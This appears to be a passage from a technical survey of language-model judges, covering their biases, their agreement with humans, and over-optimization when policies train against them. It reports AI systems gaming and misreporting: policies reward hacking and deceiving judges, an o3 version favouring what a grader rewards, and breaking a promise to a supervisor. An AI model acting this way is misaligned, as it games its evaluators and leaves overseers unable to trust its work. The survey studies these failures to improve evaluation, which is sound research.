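| Llama-3.3-70B, frozen | 63.1% | 84.5% | 73.6% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B, frozen | 67.1% | 89.9% | 85.2% | 42.9% |
| Think-J-32B, fine-tuned | 63.7% | 90.5% | 79.8% | 40.2% |
| Skywork-Critic-70B, fine-tuned | 65.8% | 90.5% | 74.5% | 40.5% |
| JudgePanel-14B, fine-tuned | 74.5% | 91.3% | 87.5% | 45.6% |

(The PPE scores are below 50%, probably because a tie counts as a third possible answer.)

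The better judges now score almost the same on RewardBench, while on JudgeBench most of them are only 10 to 20 points above guessing. The frozen DeepSeek model, which reasons at length before answering, beat all eight older fine-tuned judges on three of the four tests. Fine-tuning can still help, since JudgePanel, a fine-tuned judge a fifth of that model's size, beat it on all four tests. All of these judges are well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so the table is a better guide to what a developer can run cheaply than to what is possible.

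Yang, Hou and Yang asked what a developer gains by upgrading a judge. Their eight judges were four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. They added two models from other companies for reference.

| Dataset | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Best judge tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (419 adversarial pairs) | 46.3% | 67.8% | 90.0% (GLM-5.1) |
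| PandaLM (894 pairs) | 77.9% | 76.9% | 85.7% (MiniMax-M2.7) |
| Chatbot Arena (1,997 pairs) | 62.5% | 68.8% | 74.2% (mimo-v2-pro) |
| Judge's Verdict (200 answers) | 59.5% | 53.0% | 68.0% (GLM-5.1) |

A judge nearly twenty times as large did no better on two of the four datasets. After correction for the number of tests, the only increase in size that made a significant difference was from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and only on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. No MiniMax release was significantly better than the one before. The best judge also changed with the dataset, so a score on one kind of task is weak evidence of how well a judge will do on another.

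Drawing a different sample of Chatbot Arena questions changed a judge's accuracy by up to 3.2 points. Many of the gaps between judges on leaderboards are smaller than that.

### Order of presentation

The standard test for position bias shows the judge the same pair in both orders and counts how often the verdict follows the response.

Zheng and colleagues made this test hard on purpose by having GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice, so the two answers were similar and sometimes indistinguishable. GPT-4 gave the same verdict when the answers swapped positions on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 on 23.8%. When the verdicts were inconsistent, the judges had mostly chosen whichever answer came first. Claude-v1 did so on 75% of pairs, partly because it tended to choose the answer labelled "Assistant A". After the researchers renamed the assistants, that figure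 fell to 11.2%, but Claude-v1 then showed a bias towards the second position.

Newer judges do better but still show the bias. In the 2026 audit, swapping the order of the answers changed 32.0% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts on LLMBar and between 11.7% and 14.7% of the MiniMax models'. Across the eight judges, accuracy and the rate of changed verdicts had a correlation of −0.957, so on this dataset the more accurate judges strongly tended to be more consistent.

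Qian and colleagues' figures show how much a judge's accuracy depends on the order of the two responses. On JudgeBench, Llama-3.3-70B was right in both orders on 46.9% of pairs, changed its verdict when the order changed on 31.1%, and was wrong in both orders on the remaining 22.0%. Its headline accuracy of 63.1% is roughly the 46.9% plus half of the 31.1%. On the easier RewardBench, it changed its verdict on only 11.5% of pairs.

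Zheng and colleagues proposed asking the judge in both orders and calling a tie if its verdicts conflict. For Llama on JudgeBench, this would turn the 31.1% into ties and leave the 22.0% unchanged. They also added three worked examples to the prompt, which raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5% but made each call four times as expensive. They warned that a more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate.

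### Length

People also tend to prefer longer answers. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) points out that in the MT-Bench data, both human annotators and GPT-4 tend to pick the longer answer. Longer answers often contain more content, so verbosity bias means preferring a longer answer when the extra words add nothing. A test for it has to hold the content fixed.

Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original. A five-item list thus became a ten-item list that made every point twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), and GPT-4 preferred it in two (8.7%). All three correctly called a tie when the two answers were identical, so they could detect exact repetition across answers, even though two of them usually missed rephrased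 repetition within one.

The audit used a cruder test, adding the same harmless filler text to responses, and measured a bias of 54.7% for Qwen3-1.7B and about 13% for the MiniMax models. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that read images are also vulnerable to added words, even more than to a change of order.

Length bias is probably more harmful in training than position bias. Swapping the order of the responses or scoring them one at a time deals with position bias, but no similar fix removes a preference for longer responses, and a policy can easily learn to write more.

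### The judge's own writing

Zheng and colleagues also found that GPT-4 won about 10% more often when it was the judge than when people were, and that Claude-v1 won about 25% more often when it judged itself. GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. The researchers did not conclude that models favour their own answers, because the data were limited and it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

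One way to measure self-preference is to have a judge score its own summary of an article and another model's summary of it. *llm evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of GPT-4 scoring its own summary 3.0 and Claude 2's summary 2.0. The Claude summary's share of the combined score is 2/(2+3) = 0.4, where 0.5 would mean no preference. But GPT-4 might have scored its own summary higher because it was better.

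Language models still prefer model-written text in experiments that hold quality or content roughly constant. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to choose between products or academic papers, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models consistently favoured the model-written descriptions. In a hiring experiment whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), models preferred résumés they had written themselves to ones written by people or by other models. The estimated bias against human-written résumés was 68% to 88% after controlling for quality.

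The cause is less clear. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) discusses several explanations besides real differences in quality. A model may prefer familiar text, and its own text is the most familiar. Or it may consider a certain style good and therefore write in it, in which case it would rate that style just as highly in someone else's writing.

A clearer test would ask a model to compare its own work with human work that people had already judged better, so that quality couldn't explain a preference for its own. Suitable material exists even for the strongest models, because the research group Epoch AI gives models tasks its staff do and grades the results by the standard it sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a graphic design task in which Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graph, while an Epoch designer produced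 a clean, simple chart. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard.

The effect of self-preference on training depends on what the judge compares. If every response in a group comes from the same policy, a fixed bonus for familiar-looking text cancels out. But responses in a group vary, and a judge biased towards its own style will give higher rewards to those that resemble it. The policy would then drift towards that style whether or not people like it. The bonus doesn't cancel at all when a judge compares the policy's responses with a human reference, as in many reported win rates.

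### Repeated calls

A judge can also disagree with itself when asked the same question again, because language models normally pick their words with some randomness. Yang, Hou and Yang asked each judge the same questions several times with moderate randomness and measured the correlation between its errors, $\rho$ (not Spearman's $\rho$). This correlation is 1 if the judge is always right or always wrong on each pair, and 0 if each answer is an independent draw with the same chance of being right.

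On LLMBar, $\rho$ was between 0.944 and 0.972 for the Qwen3 judges and between 0.664 and 0.706 for the MiniMax ones. For a judge with accuracy $p$, the chance that one of two calls is right and the other wrong is

$$2p(1-p)(1-\rho)$$

For Qwen3-1.7B, that comes to between 1% and 3% of pairs. A judge with 85% accuracy and a $\rho$ of 0.7 would contradict itself on about 8%. Swapping the order changed 32% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts, so for that judge random variation is a much smaller problem than position bias. A developer who calls it twice in the same order and gets the same answer therefore has little evidence that the answer is reliable.

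### Why a vote helps so little

Taking the majority vote of several judges may correct individual mistakes. If each judge is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time with three judges and 83.7% with five.

Judges' errors are rarely independent, though. In one example from Qian and colleagues, the question was how long 20 shirts take to dry in the sun if five shirts take four hours. Both responses answered 16 hours. Of three models acting as judges, one rated the response with the clearer working higher, and another rated the two equally good. Only the third detected the error. Shirts dry at the same time, so the right answer is four hours. The majority verdict, a tie, was correct, but two of the three judges had missed the same error.

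The audit put numbers on this for votes by a single judge called repeatedly. Yang, Hou and Yang assumed that each pair has its own chance $q$ of getting a correct vote, and that $q$ varies between pairs according to a beta distribution:

$$q \sim \text{Beta}(ps,\ (1-p)s), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

When $\rho$ is high, $q$ is close to 0 or 1 for nearly every pair, and more votes just repeat the first one. For three votes with an accuracy of 70% each, the formula gives:

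| Correlation between errors | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 78.4% |
| 0.7 | 70.4% |
| 0.95 | 70.0% |

The formula's typical error was under one percentage point, whereas assuming independence was typically off by 8 to 9 points. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on LLMBar was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. Models from different companies evidently share some mistakes, at least when they get the same prompt, and voting does not remove those mistakes.

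The researchers also had pairs of judges debate for up to three rounds, which produced much larger changes. Qwen3-4B paired with GLM-5.1 gained 24.3 points and finished at 89.7%, slightly below the 90.0% that GLM-5.1 scored by itself. The weaker judge may have just adopted the stronger one's answer, in which case the debate added computation with no benefit. The result is also less certain because of a software flaw. When the software couldn't read a judge's first answer, it recorded a vote for response A, and it kept no record of how often this happened.

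### Two narrow tasks

A developer can't tell from general benchmarks whether a judge suits a particular job, so some researchers check the judge on a sample of their own data.

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer trivia questions such as those in TriviaQA. Word-for-word matching would reject correct answers that were phrased differently, so they used a frozen Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to compare each answer with the reference and score it 1 or 0. The judge agreed with human labels on 92% of 200 answers, half from before training and half from after, with a kappa of about 0.84. GPT-5 agreed with the human labels on 91% and Gemini 3 Flash on 95.5%.

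All 16 of the judge's errors were correct answers that it rejected. Neither it nor any of the five other judges accepted any of the 80 wrong answers. Wrongly rejecting answers is the better kind of error for a reward, because a policy can't earn reward from it by being wrong. But the sample is small. Zero false acceptances out of 80 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 4%, and the project made tens of millions of judge calls.

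This is about as easy as judging gets, since the judge has the right answer in its prompt. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge for a harder task. The policy reads the facts of a Chinese criminal case, lists the factors that bear on the sentence and then predicts the prison term. The judge scores the list of factors, and its score makes up a fifth of the reward. In one case, a man named Deng had cheated a victim of 50,000 yuan by pretending to own timber. The factors included the amount, his confession and the victim's forgiveness, and he got three years.

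Three legal experts rated the factors in 200 cases from 1 to 10, and the researchers combined their ratings into one. The table shows how well each language-model judge's ratings matched the combined rating.

| Marker | Pearson's $r$ | Spearman's $\rho$ | Kendall's $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 0.637 | 0.643 | 0.590 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.587 | 0.554 | 0.512 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.451 | 0.431 | 0.393 |
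| GPT-4o | 0.324 | 0.318 | 0.297 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the best judge is reasonably aligned with experts. The comparison probably makes the judge look slightly better than it is, because a combined mark from several experts is less noisy than one expert's and so easier to correlate with. The human figure presumably compares individual experts. The spread between judges is more useful. GPT-4o did worst, perhaps because it had seen less Chinese legal text, and a developer choosing a judge by general reputation could easily have picked it.

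The judge seems to have helped despite these middling correlations. After 140 training steps, the policy predicted the right range of prison terms in 38.4% of cases when the reward included the judge's score, compared with 36.2% when it didn't.

### Good overall, poor on each prompt

A correlation over a whole dataset can hide a judge's failure at the job that training gives it, which is to compare answers to the same prompt. Consider four invented answers to two questions:

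| | True quality | Judge's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question, answer A | 90 | 80 |
| Easy question, answer B | 80 | 90 |
| Hard question, answer C | 30 | 20 |
| Hard question, answer D | 20 | 30 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.95, even though the judge prefers the worse answer to both questions. The correlation is high because the judge gives higher scores to answers to the easier question.

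Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this with 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each had four responses, from Llama models of different sizes and with different instructions, and GPT-5 marked every response from 0 to 100. In **best-of-N** selection, a system generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest mark. Landesberg compared the judge's choices with a random choice and with the best possible one:

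$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of judge's choice} - \text{quality of random choice}}{\text{quality of best choice} - \text{quality of random choice}}$$

GPT-5 picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing, and recovery was only 21.0%, even though its marks had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would accept.

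To see why, split each mark into the average for its prompt and the response's difference from that average. The overall correlation is then a weighted sum of two correlations:

$$r = \sqrt{b_S b_O}\; r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{w_S w_O}\; r_{\text{within}}$$

Here $b$ is the share of the variation that lies between prompts, $w$ is the share within them, and $S$ and $O$ stand for the judge's marks and the reference scores. Landesberg found that 74% of the variation in the judge's marks and 81% of the variation in the reference scores was between prompts. The correlation within prompts was 0.27. Putting in these figures gives

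$$0.47 \approx 0.77 \times 0.53 + 0.22 \times 0.27$$

The second term is about 0.06, so nearly all of the 0.47 comes from predicting which prompts tend to get good answers. This doesn't help to choose between responses to one prompt, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's average.

Ties lowered GPT-5's accuracy. It could use 101 different marks but used only about 20, and it gave the same mark to both responses in 66.5% of pairs from the same prompt. When the marks differed, the better response got the higher mark 67.6% of the time. Counting each tie as a coin toss lowers the accuracy to 55.2%.

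Asking GPT-5 to choose between two responses recovered much of the information lost when it marked them separately. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%, though 500 of those pairs included a deliberately bad response and were very easy. Among pairs that had tied on marks but differed in the reference scores, the direct choice was right 78.5% of the time, so the judge could often tell apart responses it had marked equally. This doesn't settle whether choosing is better than scoring, because in a stricter test with four responses and a count of the tokens used, comparing every pair did worse than marking each response separately.

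The choice of test set can hide a judge's difficulty in telling similar responses apart. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad responses to the main dataset, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, even though the judge was no better at distinguishing similar responses. A policy's responses to one prompt are usually similar, so a benchmark that pairs good responses with obviously bad ones will overstate how useful a judge is for training.

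Stronger judges narrow the gap. On 500 of the prompts, five judges scored as follows:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

GPT-5.2's lead is large, but the reference scores came with the dataset and only approximate true quality. If a similar model helped produce them, some of that lead would come from GPT-5.2's similarity to that model rather than from better judgment.

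Landesberg tested selection but did no training, and the four responses in the main test came from different models or instructions. A pilot with several responses from a single model is closer to a response group. The overall correlation in the pilot was 0.70, higher than in the main test, but the judge found the best of four responses only 27.4% of the time and recovery was 2.2%. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so the exact figures mean little, but I would not expect a judge's overall correlation to predict well how often it finds the best of several responses from a single model.

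## What happens when a model is optimized against the judge

Testing a judge on a fixed set of responses measures how often it misjudges them. Training a model against the judge changes the model's responses, making high-scoring ones more common, including those the judge scored high by mistake.

Suppose all of a policy's summaries are equally good, but 1% of them have a quirk that makes the judge score them 0.5 too high. The judge scores the other 99% correctly, so it would do well on almost any test set. With a KL penalty of 0.1, however, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a quirky summary by about 148. The share of quirky summaries rises from 1% to 60%, so the same judge is now wrong about most of the summaries it scores.

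This is over-optimization, or reward hacking, in which the reward keeps rising after the work stops improving. The NetHack agent that used hallucination to pass the oracle task did something similar by exploiting a faulty success check.

### Measuring the turning point

To find out when quality starts to fall, researchers need to know the true quality of a very large number of responses, and hiring people to judge them all is too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. This gold-standard model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimized a policy against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold-standard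 model.

They optimized in two ways, with reinforcement learning and with best-of-$n$ selection. They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The gold-standard score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

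Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the small model's errors reduce it. Both constants depend on the method and the reward model. Suppose that for best-of-$n$, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25. The gold-standard score then peaks at $d = 2$, or the best of about 150 responses. At $d = 4$, or the best of about 24 million, the gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

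Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the policy could safely move further. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training because it started better, but its score peaked at almost the same distance.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not raise the gold-standard score at any given distance from it. The penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, though they caution that this result may depend on their settings.

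They suggest two main reasons for the shape of the curves. The first is ordinary noise. If a reward is true quality plus independent random error, and both follow a bell curve, then

$$\text{expected gain in quality} = \frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of error}} \times \text{gain in reward}$$

When the two variances are equal, half of any gain in reward is real. Noise of this kind slows improvement but can't reverse it. The decline must have a second cause, probably staleness, as the policy moves away from the responses the reward model was trained on.

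Gao and colleagues also used their fitted curve to estimate the gain from retraining the reward model during optimization. If the constants stay the same from round to round, splitting the same distance $d$ into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final score. They did not test this prediction. If a similar result holds for judges, a developer who never updates the judge gives up that gain.

The experiment doesn't account for any difference between the gold-standard model and real people. Gao and colleagues also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger policies.

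### How far more labels help

A judge makes labels cheap, so a developer might hope to prevent over-optimization by collecting far more of them. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much that helps. In their model, the improvement over the starting policy can't exceed

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is how much responses vary in quality, $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

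The square root of a logarithm appears because the best of $N$ random draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ is, on average, at most $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$ above the mean. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and, under the model's assumptions, give no information about any others, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those $2M$.

This ceiling rises very slowly. If every response is relevant to every prompt, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only about 21%. The formula also suggests that $K$, which sets how far the policy may move, should grow with the logarithm of the number of labels.

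Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship by training small reward models, of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on up to 300,000 comparisons and using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. A curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, and it also held when they added random errors to the labels.

In these experiments, the labeler defined the ground truth, so its only errors were random. Feedback distilled from a real judge is limited by the fixed set of comparisons and also contains the judge's systematic errors. Direct scoring avoids that limit but exposes the policy to the judge's errors at every step.

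### Small judges that imitate a large one

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* repeated Gao and colleagues' design with language-model judges. The gold-standard judge, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9. Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned from about 164,000 of these scores.

The researchers trained non-reasoning judges, which give a score immediately, and reasoning judges, which write out their thinking first. They trained the reasoning judges to imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning, a process called distillation, and then used reinforcement learning to reward them for getting close to the gold-standard score.

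Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct were then trained as policies against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. Each policy wrote eight responses per prompt, and the reward for a response was the average of the possible marks, weighted by their probabilities. The gold-standard judge graded the policies on 1,000 new prompts.

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up severely reward hacking. Most reached the highest possible reward of 9 from their training judge, while their gold-standard scores rose and then fell. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it.

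Two common safeguards also failed. The researchers gave the largest non-reasoning judge a rubric for each prompt, written by the gold-standard judge, but policies trained against it still hacked the reward. They also tried KL penalties of four strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, when training Llama against the largest judge, and none prevented reward hacking. That matches what Gao and colleagues found with reward models.

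By contrast, policies trained with the distilled reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters had gold-standard scores that rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. The next table compares these judges with others. Agreement with the gold-standard judge is given as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

| Fine-tuned judge | Agreement | Policies' gold-standard scores late in training |
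|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | High |

Agreement on fixed responses barely predicted what happened in training. Policies trained against the judge with the highest agreement hacked the reward, while policies trained against a judge almost four points lower got high gold-standard scores. In the earlier experiments with rubric prompts, more accurate verdicts also didn't always train better policies, but the reversal here is much larger.

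The researchers trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge that reasoned for an average of 43 tokens, 200 tokens or 982 tokens. The less a judge reasoned, the worse the policies trained against it scored with the gold-standard judge.

The high scores carried over to Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares each response with a baseline model's. On creative writing, the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). When the researchers read the responses, they found that these scores came from misleading the judges rather than from good writing.

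The high scores in the table are therefore not evidence of better work. They also expose a weakness in the design, which relies on the gold-standard judge being right. Gao and colleagues could detect over-optimization because the gold-standard score fell. Here, the gold-standard score rose, and so did the score from a judge made by the same company but asked to compare responses instead of scoring them, so an automatic check would have reported a success.

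The researchers also trained judges to compare pairs of responses, with each response's win rate as the reward. Training took about six times as long, but the outcome was the same. The non-reasoning judge led to severe reward hacking, and the reasoning judge produced a policy that scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on Arena-Hard-V2's harder technical prompts by deceiving GPT-4.1.

### The result for a frozen judge

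All of those judges were fine-tuned. The study includes only one run with a frozen judge, the original Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on. The rewards it gave rose quickly, but the policies improved only a little according to gpt-oss-120b, the gold-standard judge. The fine-tuned judges had a stronger effect on the gold-standard score, whether good or bad, evidently because they were trained on gpt-oss-120b's verdicts.

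This is weak evidence about frozen judges in general, because Qwen3-4B is a very small model and small frozen judges had low baseline agreement with the gold-standard judge in this study. Without reasoning or rubrics, the frozen 14-billion-parameter model's agreement was only 41.7, compared with 87.8 after fine-tuning. A much stronger frozen judge might reward real improvement for far longer.

The study gives one reason to doubt that a judge's strength alone is enough. A policy with 8 billion parameters deceived both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, neither of which had extra training for this task. The policy never trained directly against either model, although its own judge had learned to copy gpt-oss-120b. Strong frozen judges therefore do have these weaknesses, but this result doesn't show how soon a policy would find them by training against such a judge.

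### Training against stronger frozen judges

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) used gpt-oss-120b as a frozen training judge and compared it with GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper and weaker model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on medical or science questions, each with its own rubric. A panel of three stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the results.

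At each checkpoint, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met. They then calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

A rate of zero means that every new credit was accepted by at least one panel member. The measure probably understates the problem, because one vote to accept is enough to clear a credit.

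| | GPT-4o-mini | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training: medical / science | 82.9% / 75.8% | 92.1% / 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no trend |
| HealthBench score of the medical policy | Peaked at 0.293, then fell | 0.316 at the end |

Late in training, the policy trained with the weak judge mostly learned to earn credit it didn't deserve. On HealthBench, the medical policy lost a quarter of its gain between steps 200 and 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in the same way the smaller policy did.

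The two judges made the same kinds of mistake, in nearly the same proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many. In about a third of these mistakes, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In another third, it gave credit for something the answer only implied. In the rest, it accepted something merely related to what the criterion required.

A strong judge that applies its rubric correctly can still reward worse answers if the rubric is poor. The three-model panel preferred the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The science policy came closer to matching the untrained model,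 winning 37.6% of comparisons without a rubric.

A likely explanation is that about 90% of the weight in these rubrics was for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% was for avoiding faults. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing what it should contain. As training went on, the responses grew much longer and made more false claims. The panel without rubrics preferred the shorter responses, which is more convincing because language model judges usually favour long ones. But the panel is also made up of language models, so it isn't a substitute for readers.

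Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that requires no second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's own prompt, had it write responses, and then measured how likely the policy would have been to write the same responses without the rubric. The gap between the two likelihoods narrows while the policy is still learning the rubric's criteria. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it could not be used to decide when to stop training with the weak judge.

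Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern in *Rubric Dropout*, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the check. Both groups worked mainly at Scale AI, so this isn't a fully independent replication. For an 8-billion-parameter policy trained on medical questions, the HealthBench-Hard score under Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score under GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the score under Claude fell 21.5 points from its peak. A constant difference in strictness between the two judges can't explain why one score fell while the other kept rising.

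One remedy is to drop a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, omitting the same criteria for every response in a group, so that no single trick earns a reward every time. Late in training, the science policy averaged 57.4% with half the criteria dropped, compared with 50.4% with full rubrics. But the policy trained on full rubrics had peaked at 67.5%, so stopping in time would have helped much more, though a developer needs some outside check to know when to stop.

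### Which errors training finds

A judge may have many biases, and the policy won't necessarily find all of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by giving a judge biases they had chosen. A frozen Qwen3.5-27B scored each response against a rubric, and the response earned a bonus of 0.5 if it had a certain feature unrelated to the task. They tried four such features on two datasets, one of medical questions and one of detailed instructions.

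The policy, Qwen3-4B, learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. In the other two runs it never did, probably because it produced the feature by chance too rarely for training to reinforce it.

The policy found features sooner when they already tended to appear in good answers. Wang and colleagues compared the odds of each feature in successful and unsuccessful responses over the first 60 steps, before any exploitation began. On both datasets, exploitation started earlier for features with a higher odds ratio. When a feature often accompanies success, ordinary training makes it more common, and the policy then receives the bonus more often. This pattern is plausible but not established, since each dataset had only three exploited features.

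The damage was sometimes large. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without any bonus, and 36.1 after training with the most harmful bonus. A bias that barely shows up on a fixed test set could therefore ruin a training run, while a larger one might have no effect because the policy never produces the outputs it rewards.

### Policies that learn what graders want

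A policy can exploit a particular error by repeating what worked, without having any notion of a judge. A more general possibility is **reward-seeking**, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives an example from a version of OpenAI's o3 partway through training. When a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even ones, the model answered 4.

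A model can also act on such beliefs without mentioning them, so the researchers tested behaviour instead of reading the model's reasoning. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbook pages. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style, $f$, while users or developers prefer the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often they use the style:

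$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants the opposite})$$

A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that sides with users or developers has a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to several stages of one capabilities-focused o3 training run that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on. Gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and developers, changed much less, so the model wasn't simply becoming more obedient to everyone.

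They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
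| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Without any invented documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed graders wanted the task finished. Its good behaviour in the last column seems to have depended on believing that honesty would be rewarded.

Reward hacking differs from reward-seeking, since a model can learn one narrow trick without considering a grader, but the two appear to be related. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests. Its average grader gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A similar version of another model, Kimi K2.5, changed much less.

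These results don't show that frozen judges in particular cause reward-seeking, because the o3 results describe one company's training run and the invented documents were about graders in general. But if a policy trained with a judge has learned to write for graders, it may also score well with a second judge that it wasn't trained against. A high score from the second judge is therefore weaker evidence than it seems when checking the policy.

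### Judge-trained policies that did improve

Training for too long risks over-optimization, but much of the evidence above also shows real improvement before that point. Lee and colleagues' human evaluators preferred summaries from policies trained with a judge, though partly because those summaries were longer. Two later projects with frozen judges also checked their results against human judgments.

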